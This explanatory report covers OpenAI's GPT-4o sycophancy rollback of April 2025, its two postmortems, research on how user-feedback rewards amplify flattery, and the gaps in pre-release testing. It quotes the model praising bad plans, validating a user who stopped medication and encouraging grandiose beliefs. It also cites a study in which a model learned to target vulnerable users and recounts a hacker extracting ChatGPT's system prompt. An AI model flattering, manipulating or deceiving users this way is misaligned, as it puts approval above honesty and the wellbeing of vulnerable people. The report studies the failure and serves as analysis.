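# OpenAI's public postmortems on the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

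## What happened between 24 April and 2 May 2025?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version was excessively flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company published two postmortems, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May. In engineering, a postmortem explains what went wrong in a failure, why nobody caught it and what will change.

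### ChatGPT, GPT-4o and sycophancy

ChatGPT answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words and then trained further to behave as an assistant. ChatGPT began using GPT-4o in May 2024. *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) described it as a faster and cheaper version of the model behind the chatbot. A year later, OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but did not say how many of them used GPT-4o rather than another of its models.

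OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o since its launch, all concerned with personality and helpfulness, and each new version replaced the last under the same name. Users learned little about what had changed. In its August 2024 release notes, OpenAI wrote that people tended to prefer the latest version but that it could not yet tell them exactly how the answers differed. In January 2025 it mentioned a more enthusiastic use of emoji, and on 27 March it described a model that felt "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

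OpenAI can change the behavior of such a model by training it further, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine its answers. It can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users do not normally see. A new system prompt needs no retraining, so the company can put one in place within hours. The April update, however, was a new set of weights, as Lambert (2025) stressed in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*.

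Sycophancy, which users called "glazing", is a model's tendency to please the user by agreeing, flattering or validating, at the expense of honesty or the user's interest. Some researchers define it more narrowly. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Stanford paper on models that "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". That definition fits a chatbot that abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects, but it fits the events of April less well, because a model can applaud a reckless plan without stating anything false. OpenAI used the broader sense in its second post, which listed validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions alongside flattery.

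OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already said that they should not be sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reproduces part of the passage. The substance of an answer to a factual question should stay the same however the user phrases the question. The assistant may acknowledge the user's opinion, but it should not change its stance merely to agree. When someone asks for a critique of their work, it should act as a firm sounding board and not as "a sponge that doles out praise". The Model Spec states aims, and OpenAI still has to train each model to follow them and test whether it does.

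### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. That Friday its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on the social network X: "we updated GPT-4o today! improved both intelligence and personality." Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) gives this as the whole announcement. In the release notes, OpenAI wrote that it had adjusted when the model saves memories (details about a user that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations) and improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics. It had also made "subtle changes" to the model's responses to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes.

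Complaints started almost immediately. Altman soon conceded that the model "glazes too much" and promised a fix, according to the first entry (26 April) in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

Over the weekend, users posted many screenshots of the model's replies on X and Reddit. In one that circulated widely, a Reddit user had asked for an opinion on a business selling "shit on a stick". The model called the idea "genius" and "performance art disguised as a gag gift", and the user's headline said ChatGPT had recommended putting $30,000 into it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes the reply at length. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which the model told a person who felt like both "god" and a "prophet", "That's incredibly powerful. You're stepping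 into something very big". *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* (Gerken) reports on a Reddit user who had told the chatbot of a decision to stop taking medication. By the user's account, it replied, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". OpenAI declined to comment on that case.

Screenshots are weak evidence of how often the model behaved like this, because users picked the most striking replies and some had set out to provoke them. One person who asked for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness was feigning an eating disorder, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025). But a milder form turned up in ordinary work. When Goldman, a reporter at Fortune, asked for feedback on ideas for an outline, ChatGPT called the material "absolutely pivotal" and "a game-changer". OpenAI never disputed the general pattern.

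OpenAI spent the two days after the rollout monitoring early usage, internal signals and user feedback. It later wrote that it was clear by Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as it should. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) dates Altman's fuller admission to the same day. He said that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though it had some very good parts, and that fixes would follow within the week. Altman referred to more than one update, while both of OpenAI's postmortems described a single faulty one. Ethan Mollick's *Personality and Persuasion*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, also describes a model that had been growing more sycophantic for some time before the April update made the change obvious.

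Late on Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at the company, announced this as a "first fix" and wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI did not publish the old wording or the new. Both come from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who got the model to reveal its instructions before and after the change. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, set the two texts side by side, and Goldman reported the same lines from Pliny's post. The old prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences, and went on:

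> Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking.

In the new prompt OpenAI replaced this with:

> Engage warmly yet honestly with the user. Be direct; avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery.

OpenAI later confirmed that the old line in the prompt was not the cause, as Willison had first thought it was. Other observers pointed out that the line had been there since well before the flattery began. The new wording was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, explained that prompting alone would not be enough because once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and can't simply be switched off.

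On Monday 28 April OpenAI therefore began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Free users got the old model back first. In a post on Tuesday 29 April, reproduced in full in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025), Altman said the rollback was complete for them and would "hopefully" reach paying users later that day. By late Tuesday all users had an older version, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*. Lambert put the length of the episode at about three and a half days, but it was closer to five if counted from when the first users got the update on Thursday to when the last were rolled back on Tuesday.

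Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* identifies it as the model of 20 November 2024. OpenAI wrote only of the "previous" version and, in the release notes, of having reverted "the most recent update", which suggests the model of 27 March 2025. The March model seems more likely. If so, and if Altman's remark about "the last couple" of updates included the March one, users went back to a model that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also found too flattering.

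### The two postmortems

The 29 April post is about 500 words long. In it, OpenAI admitted that the update was "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributed this, in one sentence, to too much weight on short-term user feedback. It acknowledged that sycophantic interactions can be "uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress". It promised to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add more guardrails for honesty, let more users test models before release and expand its evaluations.

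Much of the post is about personalization. OpenAI argued that a single default personality could not suit all of its 500 million weekly users across every culture. It said it would let users choose among several default personalities and correct the model's behavior in real time, and that it was looking for ways to bring "broader, democratic feedback" into the defaults. The post does not give a day-by-day chronology or describe the tests that the update had gone through.

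Within hours of the rollback, Joanne Jang, then OpenAI's head of model behavior, took questions from users on Reddit. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) gives the fullest report of the session. Jang said that nobody had intended the flattery, that small shifts in training had grown into large effects, and that giving too much weight to short-term signals such as thumbs-up clicks had been a mistake. She considered system prompts too blunt for teaching a model to disagree gracefully, and said that OpenAI was relying more on training for that. She said it was also working on ways to measure sycophancy that would distinguish affirming support from uncritical agreement. She added that some people had liked the outgoing, emoji-rich personality, especially for brainstorming.

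Jang went further than the blog post on user choice. TechRadar's *ChatGPT could have multiple preset personalities for you to interact with* quotes her describing finding a default personality palatable to all users as "not feasible but we need to get somewhere". She thought ready-made presets would be easier to understand than "30 sliders on traits".

Two sources differ on what she was referring to when she said "We didn't bake in enough nuance". VentureBeat reports that she meant earlier work to reduce hallucination (confident statements that are false), which had made models hedge excessively. Georgetown Law applies the remark to the way OpenAI used feedback from users. The quotation is therefore poor evidence about the cause of the April failure.

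Altman introduced the second post on 2 May with the words "we missed the mark" (the online commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reprints them). The post is roughly 2,000 words long, four times the length of the first, and OpenAI conceded more in it. OpenAI had written of discomfort and distress in the first post, and now acknowledged that sycophantic behavior could raise safety concerns, including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

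The post opens by explaining how OpenAI makes an update, which the first post does not cover. OpenAI starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text, and uses post-training to turn it into an assistant with a particular manner. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores come from several sources, called reward signals, which cover, for instance, whether an answer is correct and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The balance among these signals shapes the finished model. OpenAI traced the April failure in part to a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

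OpenAI's review before release includes offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts in mathematics, coding, chat and other areas before any user sees it. Experienced staff also talk with the model to judge how it feels to use, in what are informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations mostly cover the direct harm a malicious user could do, but also answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. For the most capable models, OpenAI also checks for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses (red teaming). If a candidate still looks good, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others keep the old, and compares their ratings and patterns of use.

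The safety evaluations were launch-blocking, meaning a bad result could by itself stop a release, but OpenAI had no equally formal rule for a model's personality or general behavior. It publishes safety results for big launches in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and risks.

The post turns to the April update only after this. OpenAI explained what it believed had gone wrong in training and disclosed that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and that it had launched the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The post then gives a chronology from Thursday to Tuesday and lists six planned procedural changes, including a commitment to treat behavior problems as launch-blocking. OpenAI also admitted a mistake in communication. It had not announced the change proactively because it expected the update to be fairly subtle, and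 its release notes had given users too little information.

The post closes with a list of lessons and a passage about how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to turn to it for "deeply personal advice" to a degree the company had not seen even a year earlier. OpenAI had not made this use a primary focus, but now intended to make it a larger part of its safety work.

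## What does OpenAI say made the model flatter its users, and is that right?

In its 2 May post, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes to GPT-4o's training that had each looked like an improvement on its own. The company believed that together they weakened the reward signal that had kept the model from flattering people. One of the changes was a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which probably pushed the model further toward agreement. Research from before and after the episode makes this explanation plausible, but OpenAI did not publish the information outsiders would need to confirm it.

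### The training and the diagnosis

In the first stage of post-training, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by copying ideal answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns only from the scores its own answers receive. This can make its answers better than the examples it copied, but it can also teach the model any habit that raises the score, including habits OpenAI didn't want.

OpenAI's staff often test many small training changes separately, then combine them into one release candidate. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. OpenAI wrote that each reward signal "has its quirks", and judged that the combined changes had reduced the influence of its "primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not say what the primary signal measured.

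OpenAI hedged almost every part of its 2 May diagnosis. It called the diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It said user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had "likely" amplified the shift toward them. In a shorter post on 29 April, OpenAI had been more definite, writing that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". That explanation described a single mistake of emphasis, while the later one described an interaction between several changes, which is harder to foresee and to check.

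### A worked example

An invented example shows how such an interaction could arise. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can write either an honest answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The thumbs signal, which predicts users' clicks, scores the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. The total reward is a weighted average of the two.

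With a weight of 0.3 on the thumbs signal, the honest answer scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, so training still favors honesty. With a weight of 0.4, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favors flattery. The change happens at a weight of one third, because the main signal counts for less, even though it is as accurate at detecting flattery as before.

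Two changes that are harmless separately can also do harm together. Suppose OpenAI keeps the thumbs weight at 0.3 and makes another change, perhaps to the training data, that raises the flattering answer's score on the main signal from 0.6 to 0.65. The honest answer stays ahead with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher with both.

| Invented set-up | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
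|---|---|---|
| Main signal only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal added at 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Other change only | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both changes | 0.71 | 0.725 |

Someone who tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. Real training makes small adjustments over a very large number of answers, rather than choosing between two finished ones. As flattering answers become more common, the next round has more of them to reward. A slight bias toward flattery in the scores can therefore make the model noticeably more flattering. This fits Joanne Jang's remark that small shifts in training had grown into large effects.

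OpenAI did not explain how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks into scores. Lambert thought it had probably trained a reward model, a separate program that predicts which of the two a user would click. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred, whereas a click rates a single answer. Lambert considered the approach unusual but feasible. He suspected that this reward was too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to optimize the simplest one.

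### Do people reward flattery?

The diagnosis assumes that people approve of agreeable answers more readily than of honest ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), 18 months before the April update. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer in each pair. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature improved an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors. However, no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, and truthful answers also had an advantage.

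Preference models learn from such choices to predict which answer people would prefer. The same researchers tested the one for Anthropic's Claude 2 on replies to users who had stated one of 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that also explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

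In more recent work at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) objected that agreement is often the right response, since many users are correct. They used an AI grader to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement, in samples from three datasets of human choices. They then calculated how much more often people chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote between two models' answers), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment (a dataset with annotators from five countries). Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three.

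Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and minus 2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. But Chatbot Arena, the source most relevant to OpenAI's diagnosis, had by far the largest bias toward endorsing bad moral claims. Of the three sources, it is the most like ChatGPT's click data, because ordinary users judge answers to their own questions.

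Data on actual thumbs clicks supports the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for cases in which it risked distorting a user's beliefs, took over the user's moral judgments or made value-laden personal decisions for the user. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs-up at above-average rates. When beliefs were at stake, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation. Users who click may not resemble those who don't, and the pattern does not prove that users approved because of the validation. The researchers also allowed that people may simply like to defer. Still, training a model to earn those clicks would have created an incentive to produce more such conversations.

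### Does training on approval produce flattery?

A bias in the feedback matters only if training passes it on. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They considered prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divided the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. When training pursues the reward only lightly, their result reduces to:

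> change in share of agreeing answers ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before this training, and β measures how hard training pushes toward high rewards. Agreeing answers become more common if the last bracket is positive and less common if it is negative. In the invented example, it is −0.02 with a thumbs weight of 0.3 and +0.04 with a weight of 0.4. The middle term is small for a model that almost always corrects the user, because there is little sycophancy to amplify. If training pushes harder, the averages are no longer enough to predict the direction of change, because a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

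To test how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The researchers then drew several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, a simple substitute for training. Drawing more answers made the results more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

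This supports OpenAI's account in one respect. The reward models favored correction on most prompts, so an ordinary reward signal could plausibly hold sycophancy in check until another signal diluted it. But the theory assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization, and the experiment used factual questions. The April model was notorious for praising bad plans, which that work's narrower definition of sycophancy largely leaves out.

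The closest real-world parallel comes from another Meta team. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot directly on users' reactions, using the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The team used a million examples to build a reward model that predicted hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this signal (0, 0.1 or 0.3). All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

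In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 model earned 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the 0.3 model 28% more, but their average helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the 0.3 model started saying goodbye when users weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%.

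Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, and a heart expresses more warmth than a thumbs-up. But their experiment confirms several parts of OpenAI's account in a commercial product. Giving user reactions a modest weight changed the model's personality and reduced its quality somewhat in other areas, yet it still pleased users in a live trial. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals.

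Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown an extreme case of this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users played by another language model. When these users rewarded encouragement of drug use or violence, the model learned to give it within a few rounds. In another version, only 2% of users responded well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from cues about their character and behaved properly with everybody else. The researchers designed these users to reward harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are, but it does show that a small minority can be enough to teach the behavior.

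Other results suggest that none of this is inevitable. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that some forms of sycophancy grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When they instead used the same preference model to pick the best of several answers, two forms declined. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a clearer counterexample, in which selecting answers with Starling, a public reward model, made feedback on poems less sycophantic. Stronger selection reduced sycophancy further.

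Something other than clicks could also have caused the flattery. Developers also use AI judges, which score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of these criteria rewarded it anyway. Those for supportiveness penalized answers that "challenge the user's position". The team picked 20 values likely to have this effect and trained a small Llama model on each, once with criteria that favored the value and once with criteria that favored its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% in the first case and 36.93% in the second. Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. OpenAI scored answers for helpfulness and for agreement with its Model Spec, and its posts don't give enough information to rule out that such signals contributed too.

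### The role of memory

OpenAI said that in some cases a user's stored memories had made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Willison, who was already suspicious of the memory feature, thought it might be part of the cause.

Memory can affect flattery without any change to the model's weights. ChatGPT places information about the user before the question, and the model can then tailor its answer to that person's apparent views. Lambert took OpenAI's remark to mean that some people's memories and settings made the flattery worse, while most people's made no difference. He pointed out that this is very hard to test, because OpenAI would need to simulate users across the whole range of normal use.

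Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tried something similar with 953 invented personas. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree inappropriately with one of them, and sent the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing a matching profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by almost seven percentage points on average. Agreement rose in every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model behind the April episode. Another persona's profile made little difference. The matching profile's effect shrank to about 3.9 points when a long technical conversation separated it from the message.

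Memory may therefore have a broader effect than OpenAI had noticed by 2 May. The profiles in this experiment were short and explicit, whereas real memories can be sparse or out of date, and the size of the effect in ChatGPT remains unknown. The April update also changed when the model saved memories, but OpenAI did not say whether the model saved more of them as a result. If it did, the model would have had richer user profiles at the same time as the new reward signal took effect.

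### Was the thumbs signal new?

The two postmortems describe OpenAI's use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback differently. On 29 April, OpenAI presented "incorporating user signals like thumbs-up / thumbs-down feedback" as a normal part of teaching its models to apply the Model Spec. On 2 May, it wrote that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on that feedback. Willison was surprised that this appeared to be the first time the data had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting it for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, also took it to be the first use of thumbs data as an additional reward.

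Both statements can be true. OpenAI may have used clicks only indirectly before April, for example to choose training examples, and then turned them into a reward. Or it may already have had one click-based reward and added another. OpenAI said it aimed to "better" incorporate user feedback, which suggests that it had incorporated some before, and it never claimed that the signal was the first of its kind. If clicks had already been a reward for some time without trouble, the likelier fault is how much weight they received, but if they were new as a reward, the fault could lie in using them that way at all.

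Some evidence also suggests that the problem began before OpenAI introduced the new signal in April. Altman had complained of "the last couple of" updates. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first warnings to March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who were having "incredible conversations" with ChatGPT. Such emails are weak evidence about the model's training. But if the March version was already too flattering, the April signal can explain only why it became worse.

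OpenAI could have settled much of this by publishing figures. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals before and after the change, the click data, or the results of OpenAI's separate tests. OpenAI also did not report retraining the model with one change left out, which is the usual way to find out which part of a combination caused a problem. Eight versions would cover every combination of the three changes it named. Outsiders therefore have good reason to think that a click-based reward can make a model flatter people, but they have only OpenAI's word that it did so here.

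### Should clicks be a reward at all?

Lowe thought any amount of thumbs-up data in training was risky, because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's interim chief executive for a few days in 2023, called the company's use of user feedback misguided and predicted more failures like this one. He argued that reinforcement learning tends to find shortcuts to a reward, and that when the reward comes from users, the shortcut is to manipulate them. When the reward comes from solving mathematics problems, he said, the worst result is an answer that is technically correct but doesn't hold up.

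John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, suggested more narrowly, in a comment Lambert quotes, that sycophancy probably results when the person who judges an answer also wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues later conjectured the same thing but did not test it. People who share a misconception tend to prefer an answer that repeats it, and a user who has just typed the misconception is certain to share it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks always come from the person who wrote the prompt. On this view, OpenAI could keep using human feedback but collect more of it from independent raters.

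OpenAI defended the signal as "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a reasonable argument, but only for the thumbs-down data. Lambert drew the same distinction. He said people click thumbs-down out of frustration, but he had long wondered who regularly clicks thumbs-up, and thought those clicks were linked to subtle forms of engagement bait. The thumbs-down data is flawed too, since an honest answer can also annoy users.

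Lambert thought OpenAI had made a training and measurement error by complicating its training faster than it improved its tests, and by training on user data without sufficient controls. He did not conclude that the company should give up on user feedback. He also rejected the suspicion, common among people he respected, that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. The people who train model behavior at the leading companies had told him that keeping users hooked "isn't remotely on their radar".

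The New York Times investigation gives a less innocent account than OpenAI's. According to the summary in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, OpenAI had optimized the chatbot specifically to increase how much people interacted with it. The two accounts are compatible. Han and colleagues chose the heart emoji partly because users who gave more hearts were more likely to still be active a week or two later, and thumbs-up clicks also predicted this, though more weakly. Training a model to earn approval may therefore also train it to bring people back, even if nobody intends that.

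OpenAI did not promise in either postmortem to stop using clicks as a reward. On 29 April, it said it was revising how it collects and uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but did not explain how it would measure that. The six changes it listed on 2 May concern testing, review and communication, and none alters the reward signals. Its later statements about ChatGPT's personality emphasized choice. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that on 14 October 2025 Altman announced a coming version that could behave more like what people had liked about GPT-4o. He said it would use many emoji or act like a friend "only if you want".

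## What did the tests miss, and why was the update released anyway?

OpenAI did not test the April update for sycophancy before releasing it, so the model could pass every formal check while flattering users excessively. The only warning came from staff who had talked with the model and felt it was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in a small trial had liked it. In November 2025, current and former employees gave the New York Times a harsher account, saying that users had also returned more often to the version that won the trial and that staff had opened a discussion channel about its sycophancy.

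### The checks before release

The table shows what each check in OpenAI's 2 May post covered, whether a bad result could stop a launch, and what the company reported about the April update.

| Check | What it covered | Could it block a launch? | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | No formal rule for behavior | "Generally looked good" |
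| Vibe checks | How the model felt to experienced staff | No formal power | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on suicide and health | Yes | OpenAI reported no problem |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, resistance to deliberate attack | Yes, where OpenAI ran them | OpenAI did not say whether it ran them |
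| Small A/B tests | Thumbs clicks, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | No formal rule | Users seemed to like it |

The offline evaluations covered personality, so their good results are puzzling. OpenAI wrote that the behavior tests had looked especially good, and later conceded that they were not "broad or deep enough" to catch sycophancy. It did not publish the prompts or scoring rules. If the personality tests rewarded warmth or enthusiasm, flattery could have raised the model's score.

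The safety evaluations could have stopped the launch, but a model passes most of them by refusing malicious requests. In the April failure, the user usually meant no harm, and the problem was that the model agreed with them. The questions about suicide and health were more relevant, but OpenAI did not explain why they failed to detect the problem. Perhaps a model can answer a direct question about suicide properly and still applaud someone who proudly announces that they have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI was also working on tests for hallucination and deception, but in 2025 it mostly used these to track progress. In September 2026, however, it cancelled the launch of a model partly over deception, as Pearl (2026) reported in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*.

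A personality update to a year-old model may not have qualified for frontier-risk tests or red teaming, which OpenAI keeps mainly for its most capable models. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman thought it naive to separate a model's personality from its safety. People had long discussed the power of language models to persuade, yet OpenAI treated such risks as less pressing than cyberattacks and biological weapons. Hullman wondered whether the company had overlooked the use of its models for emotional support because it didn't fit a preferred picture of them as superintelligent agents. But Hullman also allowed for hindsight, since the effects of a change of tone are harder to predict than those of a specific piece of dangerous information.

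The remaining tests were the vibe checks, which OpenAI had included to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss. They depended partly on the testers' taste. Lambert described such judgments as hard because slightly odd models are common, and testers who try to work out what is wrong with one can start to doubt themselves. He also thought many people at leading AI companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may not see what an average user sees.

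### The missing sycophancy test

OpenAI wrote that it "didn't have specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy," even though its Model Spec already said that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them." Fortune quoted these lines from the Model Spec during the episode.

OpenAI admitted that it had no test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who had led the company's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that he respected OpenAI for saying so plainly and hoped it would now build a test for every goal in the Model Spec. He called testing the most important safety process in AI today, because a developer that catches bad behavior early can avoid using the model.

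OpenAI mentioned related research projects on "mirroring and emotional reliance" that had not yet become part of its deployment process. In the Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries give an example of how such work could stall. In the fall of 2024, safety researchers at OpenAI and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyzed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

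The researchers suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Outside OpenAI, tests for sycophancy already existed. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some experts were astounded to learn OpenAI had none in April 2025. By October 2023, Sharma and colleagues had tested OpenAI's own GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with three models from Anthropic and Meta, and released their code and data. They used four tests:

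- They asked for comments on a mathematical solution, an argument or a poem, then checked whether the comments changed when the user claimed to have written the work, or to like or dislike it.
- They responded to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often the model abandoned a correct one.
- They had the user tentatively suggest an answer to a factual question and measured how this affected the model's accuracy.
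- They had the user credit a famous poem to the wrong poet and counted how often the model repeated the mistake.

Sycophancy appeared consistently across the five models. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. GPT-4 was the least affected by users' suggested answers.

OpenAI could therefore have used an existing sycophancy test, but it may not have caught the April fault. The feedback test compares a model's comments on work the user likes with its comments on work the user dislikes. A model that calls everything brilliant shows little difference, so it could score well. The other three tests cover factual mistakes rather than bad plans.

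Anthropic's 2022 test was probably even narrower. Sharma and colleagues describe the research of that period as mainly proof-of-concept work in which users stated a view and the model gave answers that matched it. To catch the April behavior reliably, OpenAI would have needed prompts about weak ideas and reckless decisions, and a standard for how candid the answers should be. The earlier tests were still a starting point, and a poor result on any of them would have let the testers name sycophancy as the source of their unease.

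### How an A/B test can approve a harmful change

OpenAI's A/B tests compare aggregate measures of how users respond to two versions. An aggregate can rise while some people are much worse off. Suppose an update adds 1 point of satisfaction to 98% of chats and takes 10 points from the remaining 2%. The average change is:

> 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.98 − 0.20 = +0.78

A company that looks only at this average will approve the update. With these proportions, the average falls below zero only if the bad chats lose more than 49 points each. If the group with a small benefit were larger, the average could stay positive despite even greater harm.

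The 2% figure is invented, but the number of people at risk may not be tiny. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable to constant validation and, by some estimates, make up 5 to 15% of the population. Most of them would not necessarily be harmed in a given chat.

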